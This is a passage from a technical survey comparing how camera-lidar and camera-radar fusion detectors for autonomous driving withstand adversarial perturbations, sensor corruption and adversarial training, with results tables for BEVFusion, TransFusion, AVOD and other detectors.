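TransFusion fills its queries with lidar features. According to Zhu and colleagues, it proposes objects from the point cloud alone, while Cheng and colleagues describe a version in which combined camera and lidar features help select the lidar features. Either way, each query initially describes what the lidar recorded at some location. Altered pixels can later make the detector less confident that the location holds a car, or more confident that it holds a truck, but they are probably much less able to create a candidate where the lidar recorded nothing.

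BEVFusion takes its queries from the combined BEV map, so altered pixels can affect a box at every stage:

1. The image network produces different features.
2. The distance estimates change, which moves some features to the wrong ground cells.
3. Convolutional layers mix the camera and lidar features and spread the damage to nearby cells.
4. The detector picks its queries from this damaged map, then uses the same map to refine them into boxes.

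The third step affects even cells whose lidar features are clean. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a single layer. If the attack changes one image feature by Δ, every combined feature in which it has weight w changes by wΔ. The clean lidar features contribute the same amount as before, so they don't cancel the error.

Zhu and colleagues blame the BEV map. They compared two camera-only detectors with the same image network, BEVFormer, which builds a BEV map, and DETR3D, which doesn't. PGD with a budget of 1 changed the image features of both by about the same amount (a normalised squared error of 4.80 for BEVFormer and 4.75 for DETR3D). BEVFormer lost slightly more accuracy, falling from 37.0 to 1.6 mAP, while DETR3D fell from 34.7 to 1.8. In one BEVFormer example, the attack produced strong signals in empty parts of the map, and these became false boxes. A BEV map covers all of the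 surrounding space, most of it empty, so an attacker has many places to plant an object.

This account of BEVFusion's weakness is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The feature comparison used two camera-only models, which performed almost equally badly at a budget of 1. TransFusion and BEVFusion also differ in more than the BEV map, including how they choose their queries and whether training resized and rotated the images. A better test would keep BEVFusion's map and choose the queries from lidar features alone.

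Tests of printed patches suggest that the difference extends beyond digital noise. In Cheng and colleagues' simulations of a patch lying on the road, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 88.6 to 55.3 in the chosen scene, but TransFusion's didn't fall. A real printed patch lowered a closely related BEVFusion model's confidence in its detections of three pedestrians from 0.67 to 0.22.

### Attacks on the point cloud and on both sensors

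Zhu and colleagues also ran PGD on the point cloud alone and on both inputs together. They tested all sixteen combinations of four budgets per sensor, and plot the results but don't list the values. BEVFusion was less robust than TransFusion to attacks on the image alone, but more robust to attacks on the point cloud alone. It tended to do worse when both were attacked.

The reversal is consistent with BEVFusion relying more on its cameras. In the linear model, shifting shared weight from lidar to camera weakens lidar attacks and strengthens camera attacks. TransFusion's proposals depend on the point cloud, so shifted points can spoil them before the image has much influence. Protecting a detector against camera attacks by shifting weight to lidar may therefore make it more vulnerable to lidar attacks.

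Gradient attacks may also underestimate the weakness of lidar. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar et al., 2026) points out that many detectors first sort points into cells, a step with no useful gradient. A small shift may leave a point in the same cell and change almost nothing, while a slightly larger one moves it into another cell, but the attacker can't locate the boundary from the gradient. The first layers therefore often filter out the point noise from FGSM and PGD. The roof-point attack on MVX-Net avoids part of this problem because it adds new points instead of perturbing existing ones.

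### A test from 2026 with opposite answers for two detectors

The most direct recent comparison is *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which inserted a virtual traffic cone into nuScenes scenes and optimised it so that detectors would fail to detect it. The attacker could change the cone's colours by up to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 102 colour levels) and move parts of its surface by up to 10 cm. Fusion detectors for nuScenes combine the latest lidar scan with nine or ten earlier ones, so the simulation computed the lidar data for each scan separately as the car approached the cone.

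After finishing the altered cone, Cui and colleagues gave it to one sensor and the original to the other. The table shows each detector's average highest confidence for a traffic cone within 1 m of the true position.

| Sensor that records the altered cone | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| Camera | 0.372 | 0.049 |
| Lidar | 0.241 | 0.366 |
| Both | 0.180 | 0.017 |

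Altering the lidar data lowered BEVFusion's confidence by 46%, and altering the image lowered it by 16%. For DeepInteraction, altering the image lowered confidence by 91%, and altering the lidar data lowered it by 33%. The object and the perturbation limits were the same, so which sensor was more vulnerable depended on the detector. This agrees with the margin bound, in which a source's vulnerability comes from the weight and sensitivity the model gives it.

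BEVFusion resisted the camera attack surprisingly well, given its collapse in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that the cone covers only a small part of one camera's image, while PGD could alter every pixel from six cameras. Cheng and colleagues found that BEVFusion is sensitive to changes across the whole scene, whereas DeepInteraction is sensitive mainly to changes on the objects. An attack confined to an object would then exploit most of DeepInteraction's weakness but only part of BEVFusion's.

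Cui and colleagues optimised the cone against both sensors together and didn't optimise it again for either one alone, so the test doesn't measure the best attack on each sensor. They also chose the shape for BEVFusion with the altered colours already applied, but for DeepInteraction with the original colours. The camera results include the effects of both the new colours and the new shape on the image.

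The attack is new, but the detectors date from 2017 (AVOD), 2019 (MMF and MVX-Net) and 2022 (BEVFusion, DeepInteraction and TransFusion). White-box tests that isolate one sensor on newer fusion detectors are hard to find. *Agent-OBJ*, also from November 2026, attacks fusion detectors with a single object that both sensors record, so it can't show how much each sensor contributes to the failure.

### Why the ranking depends on the budgets

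The experiments that compared both sensors on one detector gave the attacker very different things to change:

| Detector | Camera attacker could change | Lidar attacker could change | Weaker sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVOD | Every pixel | The position of every point | Lidar |
| MMF | Shape and colours of a rooftop object | Shape of the object | Camera |
| BEVFusion | Shape and colours of a cone | Shape of the cone | Lidar |
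| DeepInteraction | Shape and colours of a cone | Shape of the cone | Camera |

Even with the same kind of attack, a different budget can reverse the ranking. Suppose some lidar attack costs both TransFusion and BEVFusion 30 points of mAP. The results for PGD on images show how the camera would compare:

| Image budget | mAP lost, TransFusion | mAP lost, BEVFusion | Weaker sensor, TransFusion | Weaker sensor, BEVFusion |
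|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.4 | 24.4 | Lidar | Lidar |
| 1 | 18.5 | 37.8 | Lidar | Camera |
| 2 | 31.0 | 49.4 | Camera | Camera |

Which sensor appears weaker depends on the chosen image budget. Lidar appears weaker in both detectors at a budget of 0.5, but the camera does at 2, even though a person can't see the image changes at either budget. Lidar budgets also vary between studies. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a set of tests for lidar-only detectors, limits point shifts to between 5 and 10 cm. Wang and colleagues trained AVOD with a budget of 15 cm along each axis, which allows a point to move up to 26 cm.

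A fairer comparison would use one trained detector and the same scenes, loss and score for both sensors. Both attackers would have the same knowledge and computing time, and both would either adapt to each frame or find one pattern for all scenes. Each sensor should face the strongest attack for its type of data, which for lidar probably means adding and deleting points as well as moving them. The results should cover a range of budgets, as Zhu and colleagues' sixteen combinations do, because a single pair gives too little information.

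Colour levels and centimetres cannot be compared directly, but one can find, for each sensor, the smallest budget at which the detector does worse than a version without that sensor. For BEVFusion's cameras, this threshold is roughly 0.2 colour levels. For its lidar, it would be the smallest shift that brings mAP below 33.3, the score that Cheng and colleagues list for the camera-only version. The two thresholds would mean the same thing, and an engineer could compare each with the noise its sensor normally produces. If the lidar threshold were 10 cm, for instance, it would be five times the stated accuracy of the nuScenes lidar, while the camera threshold is about a fifth of the smallest step an image can store.

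## Experiments with random and natural corruption of one sensor

Sensors also fail without an attacker. Glare or darkness spoils a camera image, and a lidar can pick up pulses from another car's lidar. Corruption tests measure how much accuracy a detector loses to such faults. The experimenter corrupts every scene by the same procedure and doesn't need the detector's gradients.

### What a corruption test measures

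Many of these tests follow a design for image classifiers by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They chose 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow and fog, and gave each one five levels of severity. For a set C of corruptions, they define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,P\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big],$$

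the probability of a correct answer, averaged over the corruptions. Adversarial robustness instead concerns the worst small perturbation for a particular model. A model can have one without the other. In their tests, a defence called Adversarial Logit Pairing made a classifier much more stable under common perturbations, even though attackers had already found a way around it.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated that a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the best adversarial one to change the answer of a linear classifier with d input numbers. The same holds for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between classes doesn't curve too much. For a 1600 × 900 colour image, √d is about 2,080. But an attacker who can combine a random 1% of the possible directions needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum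 length.

The factor √d arises because random changes mostly cancel out. Suppose a score is a sum of n colour values, each with a weight of +w or −w. FGSM with a budget of ε lowers the score by εwn, whereas noise with standard deviation σ typically changes it by σw√n. A 1280 × 380 colour image has about 1.46 million values. In an image that size, noise with a standard deviation of 191 levels, as in Kim and Ghosh's experiment, would change the score about as much as FGSM with a budget of 0.16 levels. A real detector isn't linear, so the figure is only illustrative.

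A corruption test can reveal a weakness but can't rule out a worse one. If some noise within a perturbation budget lowers a detector's AP by 10 points, the strongest attack within that budget lowers it by at least as much, possibly to zero.

### Three ways to train with noise

Kim and Ghosh trained AVOD on 3,712 KITTI frames to detect cars and tested it on another 3,769. They used two kinds of corruption. One adds Gaussian noise to every colour value or every point coordinate. The other, downsampling, keeps only 16 of the lidar's 64 lasers or blacks out three of every four image rows.

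They compared ordinary training with three procedures. All three alternate between corrupted and clean batches, so that the network keeps learning from normal data. They differ in what they do with a corrupted batch:

1. TrainASN (all-source noise) corrupts both sensors' data and updates the network on the resulting loss.
2. TrainSSN (single-source noise) makes one copy of the batch with a corrupted image and another with corrupted lidar data. It computes the loss on each copy and updates the network on the copy with the higher loss.
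3. TrainSSNAlt corrupts the sensors in turn, one per corrupted batch, without comparing losses.

If the loss is 0.8 with a noisy image and 1.3 with noisy lidar data, TrainSSN updates the network on the noisy lidar data. TrainSSNAlt updates it on noise in whichever sensor is next, even if the network is already robust to noise in that sensor. TrainSSN directly minimises the MAXSSN loss from the linear analysis, but with two sensors it needs three forward passes per corrupted batch, and each extra sensor adds one more.

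### The latent ensemble layer

Kim and Ghosh also changed how AVOD combines features. The original detector averages the first camera channel with the first lidar channel, the second with the second, and so on. This works best if matching channels carry the same kind of information. Their latent ensemble layer stacks the channels from both sensors and computes each output channel j as

$$\hat z_j=\phi\Big(\sum_k w^{(j)}_k z_k\Big),$$

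where z_k is the k-th channel in the stack, the weights w come from training, and φ replaces negative values with zero. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes many of them towards zero, so each output draws on only a few channels. One output might combine a camera channel with two lidar channels, while another uses lidar alone.

For example, if noise raises a camera feature by 8, the average in the original AVOD rises by 4. In the new layer, an output with a weight of 0.2 on that feature rises by 1.6 before φ is applied, and an output that uses only lidar features doesn't change. However, the weights are the same for every scene, so the layer can't reduce the camera's influence in scenes where the camera is faulty.

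### AVOD with noise in one sensor

The table shows AP for 3D car detection. MinAP is the lower of the two AP scores obtained by adding Gaussian noise to one sensor at a time, averaged over five evaluations.

| Fusion | Training | Clean, easy | Clean, moderate | Clean, hard | minAP, easy | minAP, moderate | minAP, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Ordinary | 76.4 | 72.7 | 66.9 | 47.4 | 41.8 | 36.5 |
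| Mean | TrainASN | 76.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 61.5 | 52.7 | 47.3 |
| Mean | TrainSSN | 76.3 | 67.1 | 66.5 | 71.7 | 62.1 | 56.8 |
| Mean | TrainSSNAlt | 77.5 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| New layer | Ordinary | 77.8 | 67.7 | 66.3 | 62.0 | 54.0 | 47.2 |
| New layer | TrainASN | 75.0 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 74.2 | 58.3 | 56.1 |
| New layer | TrainSSN | 74.3 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 68.2 | 60.4 | 56.0 |
| New layer | TrainSSNAlt | 76.0 | 66.4 | 64.4 | 68.6 | 55.5 | 54.4 |

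With mean fusion, TrainSSN raised minAP for easy cars from 47.4 to 71.7, less than 5 points below its clean score. The new layer reached 62.0 without training on noise, slightly more than TrainASN achieved with mean fusion.

With only two sensors, minAP is the lower of the two APs under single-sensor noise, and adding maxDiffAP gives the higher one. For ordinary training with mean fusion, the higher AP is 47.4 + 26.7 = 74.1 on easy cars. Noise lowered AP by 29 points in one sensor and by only 2 in the other, but Kim and Ghosh's tables don't show which sensor caused the larger drop.

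The same sum makes the new layer look worse. Its maxDiffAP with ordinary training was only 3.8, so the higher of its two scores was about 65.7. Compared with mean fusion, the layer gained about 15 points under noise in one sensor but lost about 8 under noise in the other. On moderate cars it gained 12 and lost 9. Much of the better balance came from losing robustness on the stronger side, as happens in the linear model when shared weight moves from one source to the other. TrainSSN with mean fusion did better, greatly improving the lower score and slightly improving the higher one. Yang and colleagues later tested the layer against PGD, a much harder test.

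When Kim and Ghosh added noise to both sensors, AVOD with mean fusion and ordinary training scored 28.1 on easy cars. TrainASN, which was designed for this situation, reached 61.3, but TrainSSN reached 69.3 and TrainSSNAlt 71.6. Kim and Ghosh suggest that corrupted feature extraction, combined with the limits of mean fusion, lowered TrainASN's score. With the new layer, TrainASN scored highest, at 74.2.

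### Where TrainSSN did not win

No training procedure was best in every case. With the new layer, TrainASN beat TrainSSN by 6 points on easy cars, while TrainSSN led by 2 points on moderate ones. When Kim and Ghosh retrained only the later layers of the mean-fusion detector, TrainSSNAlt beat TrainSSN at every difficulty, including by 7.6 points on easy cars. This is surprising because TrainSSNAlt leaves out the maximum that defines the loss. To explain its good results elsewhere, they suggest that indirect training may be enough with two sources, and that training the whole network lets the features adapt. The second reason can't apply here because the feature extractors stayed fixed.

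TrainSSN clearly performed best under downsampling. With the new layer, it reached a minAP of 73.3 on easy cars, compared with 65.7 for TrainASN, 64.8 for TrainSSNAlt and 61.7 for ordinary training. It also led by about 4 points on moderate and hard cars.

Training with noise also lowered clean accuracy on moderate-difficulty cars, a loss that a NeurIPS reviewer objected to. With mean fusion, TrainSSN reduced 3D AP from 72.7 to 67.1 and the BEV score from 86.5 to 79.6.

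The scoring may exaggerate this drop. KITTI then averaged precision at only 11 recall levels, so a detector that narrowly missed one level could lose several points. The clean BEV scores for moderate cars fit this explanation. Apart from one near 70, all lie either between 77 and 80 or between 84 and 88. These jumps could also affect some of the gaps in minAP.

The five evaluations vary only the test noise, so the confidence intervals, most of them narrower than ±1 point, don't include the variation from retraining the same network. Leads of one or two points may therefore be due to chance. Kim and Ghosh also trained the networks on the same kind of corruption they tested on, which Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage because it doesn't measure robustness to new faults. Kim and Ghosh could have trained on Gaussian noise and tested on downsampling, but they report no such experiment.

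### Corrupted images on newer detectors

In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu and colleagues applied 12 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions to nuScenes images at severity level 3 of 5 and left the lidar data clean. The table gives mAP for some of the corruptions, with the camera-only BEVFormer for comparison.

| Image corruption | BEVFormer | TransFusion | BEVFusion |
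|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 67.2 | 68.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 16.5 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Motion blur | 24.2 | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Zoom blur | 2.7 | 65.5 | 61.9 |
| Brightness | 35.0 | 67.1 | 66.8 |

Zoom blur made the images almost useless to BEVFormer but lowered TransFusion's score by only 1.7 points and BEVFusion's by 6.6. Gaussian noise lowered BEVFusion's mAP by 5 points, whereas PGD with an invisible change of one colour level lowered it by 38. Altered images can therefore greatly reduce BEVFusion's accuracy, although the corruption results alone would suggest that it hardly needs its cameras.

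*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* proposes that if one sensor fails, a fusion detector should do no worse than a detector that uses only the other. TransFusion met this standard under zoom blur, where its mAP of 65.5 equals the lidar-only score that Cheng and colleagues list. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that BEVFusion beat its lidar-only version under most camera corruptions, though only barely under motion blur or when some cameras failed. With darkened images, BEVFusion missed the standard because its NDS was 67.9, below the lidar-only 69.3.

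The detectors did much worse on real night scenes than under simulated corruption. Zhu and colleagues found that TransFusion's mAP was 67.3 by day and 39.8 at night, and BEVFusion's was 68.5 and 43.9. The difference could come from the camera images, since darkness hardly affects lidar, or from the different objects in day and night scenes. This comparison can't separate the two causes.

### Corrupted lidar data

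*Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) lists results for noise in each sensor separately, some from earlier papers and some from its own tests. The table shows a selection of the results for Gaussian noise, with AP for cars at moderate difficulty on KITTI and mAP on nuScenes.

| Detector | Dataset | Clean | Lidar noise | Camera noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPNet | KITTI | 82.7 | 60.9 | 80.6 |
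| LoGoNet | KITTI | 85.0 | 61.9 | 84.3 |
| MVX-Net | KITTI | 78.6 | 72.2 | 70.5 |
| Focals Conv-F | KITTI | 85.9 | 81.5 | 81.4 |
| BEVFusion | nuScenes | 68.5 | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| DeepInteraction | nuScenes | 69.9 | 57.5 | 66.5 |
| MoME | nuScenes | 71.2 | 70.0 | 62.1 |

The scores are averages over five severities, except for MoME, which Thai and colleagues tested only at the second. Lidar noise did far more damage than camera noise to EPNet and LoGoNet, the two did about equal damage to Focals Conv-F, and camera noise did more damage to MoME. Lidar corruption is therefore not always worse, although *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that it reduced accuracy more than camera corruption in every model tested there. As with attacks, which sensor's noise does more damage also depends on how strong the experimenter makes each kind.

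Scores under random or natural corruption are a poor guide to robustness against lidar attacks, as MVX-Net shows. Gaussian noise on the lidar points lowered its AP by about 6 points, but in an experiment by Yang, Ji and colleagues, adding 200 well-placed lidar points made it miss 99% of cars.

An average over corruptions can also hide a failure on one of them. MoME was trained to handle sensor failures and sends each candidate object to a camera, lidar or joint branch. Its mean score over 21 corruptions was 62.2, slightly above BEVFusion's 61.4. But crosstalk, the interference between lidars, reduced MoME's mAP from 71.2 to 10.8, while BEVFusion lost only about one point.

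The difference between the sensors is largest when one is missing completely. TransFusion's mAP was 61.6 without camera images but 0 without lidar. *CrossRay3D* (2025) attributes this failure to TransFusion's two-stage design, in which the first stage proposes objects from lidar. MoME, which can send objects to its camera branch, still scored 42.4 without lidar.

Thai and colleagues also propose adding small networks to a trained detector to correct the camera and lidar features just before fusion. They train only these networks, using randomly corrupted data. This raised the average score of Focals Conv-F over 20 corruptions from 73.7 to 77.0 without reducing its accuracy on clean data. MoME's score under crosstalk rose only from 10.8 to 16.3, and the correction didn't help when lidar data was missing altogether.

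### Camera and radar

Radar measures distance with radio waves and returns far fewer points than lidar. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested five camera–radar models on nuScenes. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to each pixel in the image.

Zhou and colleagues altered one sensor's data at a time. The eight camera perturbations were three ordinary blurs, four kinds of motion blur and the distortion from an extra lens. For radar, they changed the measured distances, removed points or added false ones. The table compares vertical motion blur with the strongest setting of each radar perturbation. It gives mAP for the two detectors and mean depth error, where lower is better, for the other models.

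| Model | Clean, camera tests | Weakest blur | Strongest blur | Clean, radar tests | Distances off by 200% | 70% of points removed | 50% false points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (mAP) | 36.3 | 29.0 | 27.2 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 37.2 |
| CRN (mAP) | 47.3 | 40.7 | 35.4 | 57.5 | 53.0 | 55.9 | 53.7 |
| RC-PDA (error) | 0.83 | 1.23 | 2.28 | 0.88 | 1.07 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Cam&mmWave (error) | 2.04 | 7.16 | 10.42 | 2.04 | 2.31 | 2.09 | 2.07 |
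| DORN (error) | 2.38 | 4.87 | 10.33 | 2.26 | 2.64 | 2.31 | 2.29 |

The clean scores differ between the two sets of tests for four of the models, so only the changes within each set are comparable. The strongest blur multiplied Cam&mmWave's error by about five and DORN's by more than four. No radar perturbation raised any model's error by more than about 21%. Blur reduced the mAP of both RADIANT and CRN by about 25%, while altered radar data reduced it by at most 4% for RADIANT and 8% for CRN. Adding 10% false radar points raised both detectors' mAP slightly, which suggests that differences of less than a point mean little.

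The camera results for the two detectors probably understate the harm that camera corruption can do, because Zhou and colleagues altered images from only the front camera of the six in nuScenes. Under nearly every strong perturbation, RADIANT's mAP stopped falling at about 27 and CRN's at about 35, roughly three quarters of each detector's clean score. This would make sense if the perturbations hid most objects in front of the car and left the other five views intact. If so, clean radar data did little to recover the hidden objects, and blurring all six cameras would do much more damage.

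Besides the models' dependence on the camera, Zhou and colleagues point to the detectors' common practice of finding candidate objects in the image first and keeping only the radar points that match one. Some detectors can also fall back on the camera when the radar data is poor. The depth models use radar distances more directly, which would explain why false distances affected them more.

The perturbations that the study calls attacks follow fixed procedures and use neither gradients nor feedback from the model. Weak effects from random radar changes therefore don't show that radar is safe from an optimised attack. Suppose a car returns four radar points in a scene with 200. Removing 70% of all points at random leaves the car with at least one about three times out of four. An attacker could delete exactly those four, which are 2% of the total. The matching step discards false points that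 land away from any candidate object, but an attacker could place false points where they match an object and give it the wrong distance.

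## Adversarial training on one sensor or on both

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data. Unlike training on random noise, it computes each perturbation against the detector's current weights, so the attacks adapt as the detector improves. With a single input x, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

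For each batch, the training program first holds the weights θ fixed and searches for a damaging δ. It then holds δ fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss on the altered data.

### Which sensor to attack during training

With a camera image x₁ and lidar data x₂, there are three ways to set up the inner maximum:

1. Single-source training always attacks the same sensor, for example the camera: $\max_{\delta_1}L(f(x_1+\delta_1,x_2),y)$.
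2. Joint training attacks both sensors at once: $\max_{\delta_1,\delta_2}L(f(x_1+\delta_1,x_2+\delta_2),y)$.
3. Worst-source training attacks each sensor separately and trains on whichever attack gives the higher loss: $\max_i\max_{\delta_i}L(f(x_i+\delta_i,x_{-i}),y)$. This is the ADVMAXSSN loss from the linear analysis.

In the linear model, suppose again that each source has a private weight of 1, the two sources divide a shared weight of 4, and the model always fits clean data exactly. The table shows how much margin an attack on one source removes after each of the three kinds of training.

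| Training | Shared weight on sources 1 and 2 | Source 1 attacked | Source 2 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always attack source 1 | 0 and 4 | 1ε | 5ε |
| Attack both at once | Any split from 0 and 4 to 4 and 0 | 1ε to 5ε | 5ε to 1ε |
| Attack each, train on the worse | 2 and 2 | 3ε | 3ε |

Single-source training protects against attacks on source 1 by moving all the shared weight to source 2, which makes attacks on source 2 more damaging than under an even split. The linear model therefore predicts that training against attacks on one sensor reduces robustness to attacks on the other.

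An attacker who may alter both sensors can also leave one alone, so the joint loss is never below the worst-source loss. A detector with a low joint loss therefore resists single-source attacks too. But joint training may reduce clean accuracy in order to lower a loss that no single-source attacker can cause. For example, if the loss in some scene is 0.5 with the camera attacked, 0.6 with lidar attacked and 3.0 with both attacked, joint training is aimed at reducing the 3.0, although a single-source attacker can cause a loss of at most 0.6.

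### Single-source training on the YOLO detectors

Wang and colleagues tried single-source and joint adversarial training on their early and late fusion detectors. The perturbation budgets were 2 colour levels for images and 0.3 m per coordinate for lidar points. In some runs the training attack could change the whole image or point cloud, and in others only the pixels or points inside cars' bounding boxes.

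The training attacks used a fast version of FGSM that starts from a random point within the budget. For example, a colour value of 120 might start at 120.7. A step of 2 then takes it to 118.7 or to 122.7, which the projection reduces to 122. The method adds one gradient computation per batch, compared with ten for ten-step PGD. The tests used PGD.

The table shows how adversarial training changed early fusion's accuracy on Waymo under attack, compared with the undefended model. The paper plots these results but doesn't list the values.

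| Training attack | Test: whole image | Test: car pixels | Test: whole point cloud | Test: car points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Worse, except at large budgets | Worse | Much worse | Much worse |
| Car pixels | Little change | Little change | Worse | Worse |
| Whole point cloud | Mostly worse | Mostly worse | Better | Worse |
| Car points | Mostly worse | Mostly worse | Better | Worse |

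Training on whole-image attacks lowered early fusion's clean mAP from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made the detector less accurate under the attack used in training, except at budgets so large that every model did badly. Late fusion gained some robustness to whole-image attacks, but not to attacks on car pixels.

These scores under attack reflect both a detector's clean accuracy and how much the attack reduces it. The trained early fusion model started 0.161 mAP below the undefended one but was no longer behind at the largest budgets, so the attack must have reduced the undefended model's mAP by at least 0.161 more at those budgets. Training made the detector less sensitive to changes in the image, but the loss in clean accuracy outweighed this benefit at every budget that left a usable detector.

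Adversarial training on lidar was less harmful. Early fusion's clean mAP fell to 0.301 after training on the whole point cloud and to 0.338 after training on car points. Both kinds of training clearly helped against attacks on the whole point cloud. But when the attacker could move only the points on cars, the undefended model was quite robust and did better than every adversarially trained version.

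### Damage to the other sensor

Wang and colleagues call the cross-source side effect a "cross-channel externality" and found it in both directions. Whole-image training greatly reduced accuracy under both kinds of lidar attack, while lidar training usually reduced accuracy under image attacks, but by less. In both directions, the side effect was weaker when the training attack stayed inside car boxes. The one exception to the harm from lidar training was late fusion trained on car points, which resisted image attacks about as well as the undefended model.

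The direction of the effect agrees with the linear model, but its size is hard to interpret. After whole-image training, early fusion's mAP is only 0.200 even with unperturbed lidar data, so much of its poor score under lidar attacks may reflect lost clean accuracy rather than greater dependence on lidar. Each model's drop from its own clean score would be a better measure. Testing the detector with each sensor's data removed, before and after adversarial training, would also show directly whether training made it rely more on the sensor that was left unperturbed.

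In the linear model, moving weight away from a source always makes attacks on it weaker and never changes clean accuracy. The model therefore doesn't predict that single-source training will reduce robustness to attacks on the same sensor, so the YOLO results need further explanation.

### Joint training and attacks inside car boxes

Joint training on both sensors worked slightly better than training on one. It made early fusion somewhat more robust than the undefended model to attacks on the whole image and on the whole point cloud. Late fusion still did worse than its undefended version under image attacks, and every jointly trained model did worse than its undefended version under attacks on car points.

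Joint training with attacks inside car boxes almost always gave better results than the other kinds of joint training, even when the test attack covered the whole image or point cloud. It also cost the least clean accuracy on KITTI, as the table of clean mAP shows. (AVOD's scores are for cars only.)

| Training attack | Image only | Early fusion | Late fusion | AVOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.441 | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.744 |
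| Whole image | 0.346 | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.685 |
| Car pixels | 0.380 | 0.441 | 0.422 | 0.709 |
| Whole point cloud | – | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.653 |
| Car points | – | 0.412 | 0.417 | 0.699 |
| Both sensors, whole | – | 0.424 | 0.405 | 0.672 |
| Both sensors, cars only | – | 0.446 | 0.428 | 0.713 |

Attacks inside car boxes did less harm to clean accuracy in all ten comparisons. With only 118 test frames, a single difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance, but the consistent direction probably isn't, even though the comparisons share the same frames.

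The collapse on Waymo also looks less typical in light of the KITTI results. With whole-image training, early fusion lost 14% of its clean mAP on KITTI, compared with 45% on Waymo. The image-only detector lost 22% on KITTI, so the loss there wasn't specific to fusion. One difference between the two experiments is that the KITTI detectors started from weights trained on Waymo.

### Is it overfitting to the attack?

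Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to an unrealistic training attack. If an attacker can alter every pixel, the detector has to treat the whole image as unreliable, and its predictions become too conservative. In one of their examples, late fusion drew a very large box around a car after whole-image training. Such a box contains the car but is of little use to a planner, which needs the car's boundaries. It may also not count as a detection under KITTI, which requires an overlap of 0.7. If a car's true box is 100 × 60 pixels and the predicted box around it is 125 × 75, the overlap is 6,000/9,375, or 0.64.

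The attack may also have encouraged these boxes by raising the part of the loss that measures errors in box position and size, rather than the part for confidence. A detector trained on shifted box edges may learn to draw larger boxes. An attack on confidence scores might have caused a different failure.

"Overfitting" is also an odd term for what happened to early fusion. A model overfitted to whole-image attacks should resist them, but this one did worse against them at most budgets. It could have learned to resist attacks only on its training scenes, which would be overfitting, but the paper doesn't report accuracy under attack on those scenes. If it didn't, "underfitting" seems a better description, since the detector failed to learn a task that was too hard for it or for the training procedure.

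A comparison with the single-sensor detectors supports this. A fusion network that ignored the image could match the depth-only detector's mAP of 0.238 on Waymo, and no image attack could reduce that score. Whole-image training gave a clean mAP of 0.200. Similarly, whole-lidar training gave 0.301, although a network that ignored lidar could have matched the image-only detector's 0.322. The training procedure seems to have missed simpler and more robust solutions, though this comparison isn't proof because training lowers the loss rather than directly raising mAP.

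The fast training method is a plausible explanation, because training on one-step attacks can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses almost all resistance to PGD while still resisting FGSM. Two results count against this explanation. The same method made the image-only detector more robust, at least at budgets up to 5. Wang and colleagues also tried a slower, conventional learning-rate schedule and trained until the detector stopped improving, which gave no additional robustness, though they seem to have kept the one-step attack. Testing the trained detectors with both FGSM and PGD would show whether catastrophic overfitting occurred.

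Another possibility is a shortage of clean data. The training objective contains only attacked inputs, whereas Kim and Ghosh alternated clean and corrupted batches. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* reports that fine-tuning only on noisy data greatly reduced clean accuracy. Car-box training leaves most of each scene untouched, including nearly all pedestrians and cyclists, so it may work better because it mixes in clean data rather than because the attack is more realistic. The car-box attack is also weaker, which could explain the difference too. To separate these explanations, one could train with whole-image attacks in every second batch or with a smaller attack budget. If either worked as well as car-box training, the location of the attack would not explain the benefit.

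One further experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that the training attack was too strong. Wang and colleagues trained early fusion on image perturbations computed on the image-only detector. These transferred perturbations harmed fusion detectors less than white-box ones did, so training on them should have been easier, but it badly damaged clean accuracy.

### AVOD behaves more as the theory predicts

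Wang and colleagues got different results with the AVOD detector, which they trained on KITTI using a conventional learning-rate schedule and a lidar budget halved to 0.15 m. Adversarial training on either sensor alone slightly increased robustness to attacks on that sensor and reduced robustness to attacks on the other, as in the linear model.

After joint training, AVOD resisted lidar attacks about as well as it did after lidar training alone, and it resisted image attacks far better. However, lidar training had weakened AVOD against image attacks, so the large gain mainly shows that joint training avoids this side effect, not that it protects the camera much better than image training does.

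AVOD differs from the YOLO detectors in architecture, lidar format and training schedule, and it detects only cars, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. But it does show that single-source training does not always harm the sensor it is meant to protect. The video and sound experiment by Yang, Wei and colleagues is consistent with this, since adversarial training improved accuracy under attack without reducing clean accuracy.

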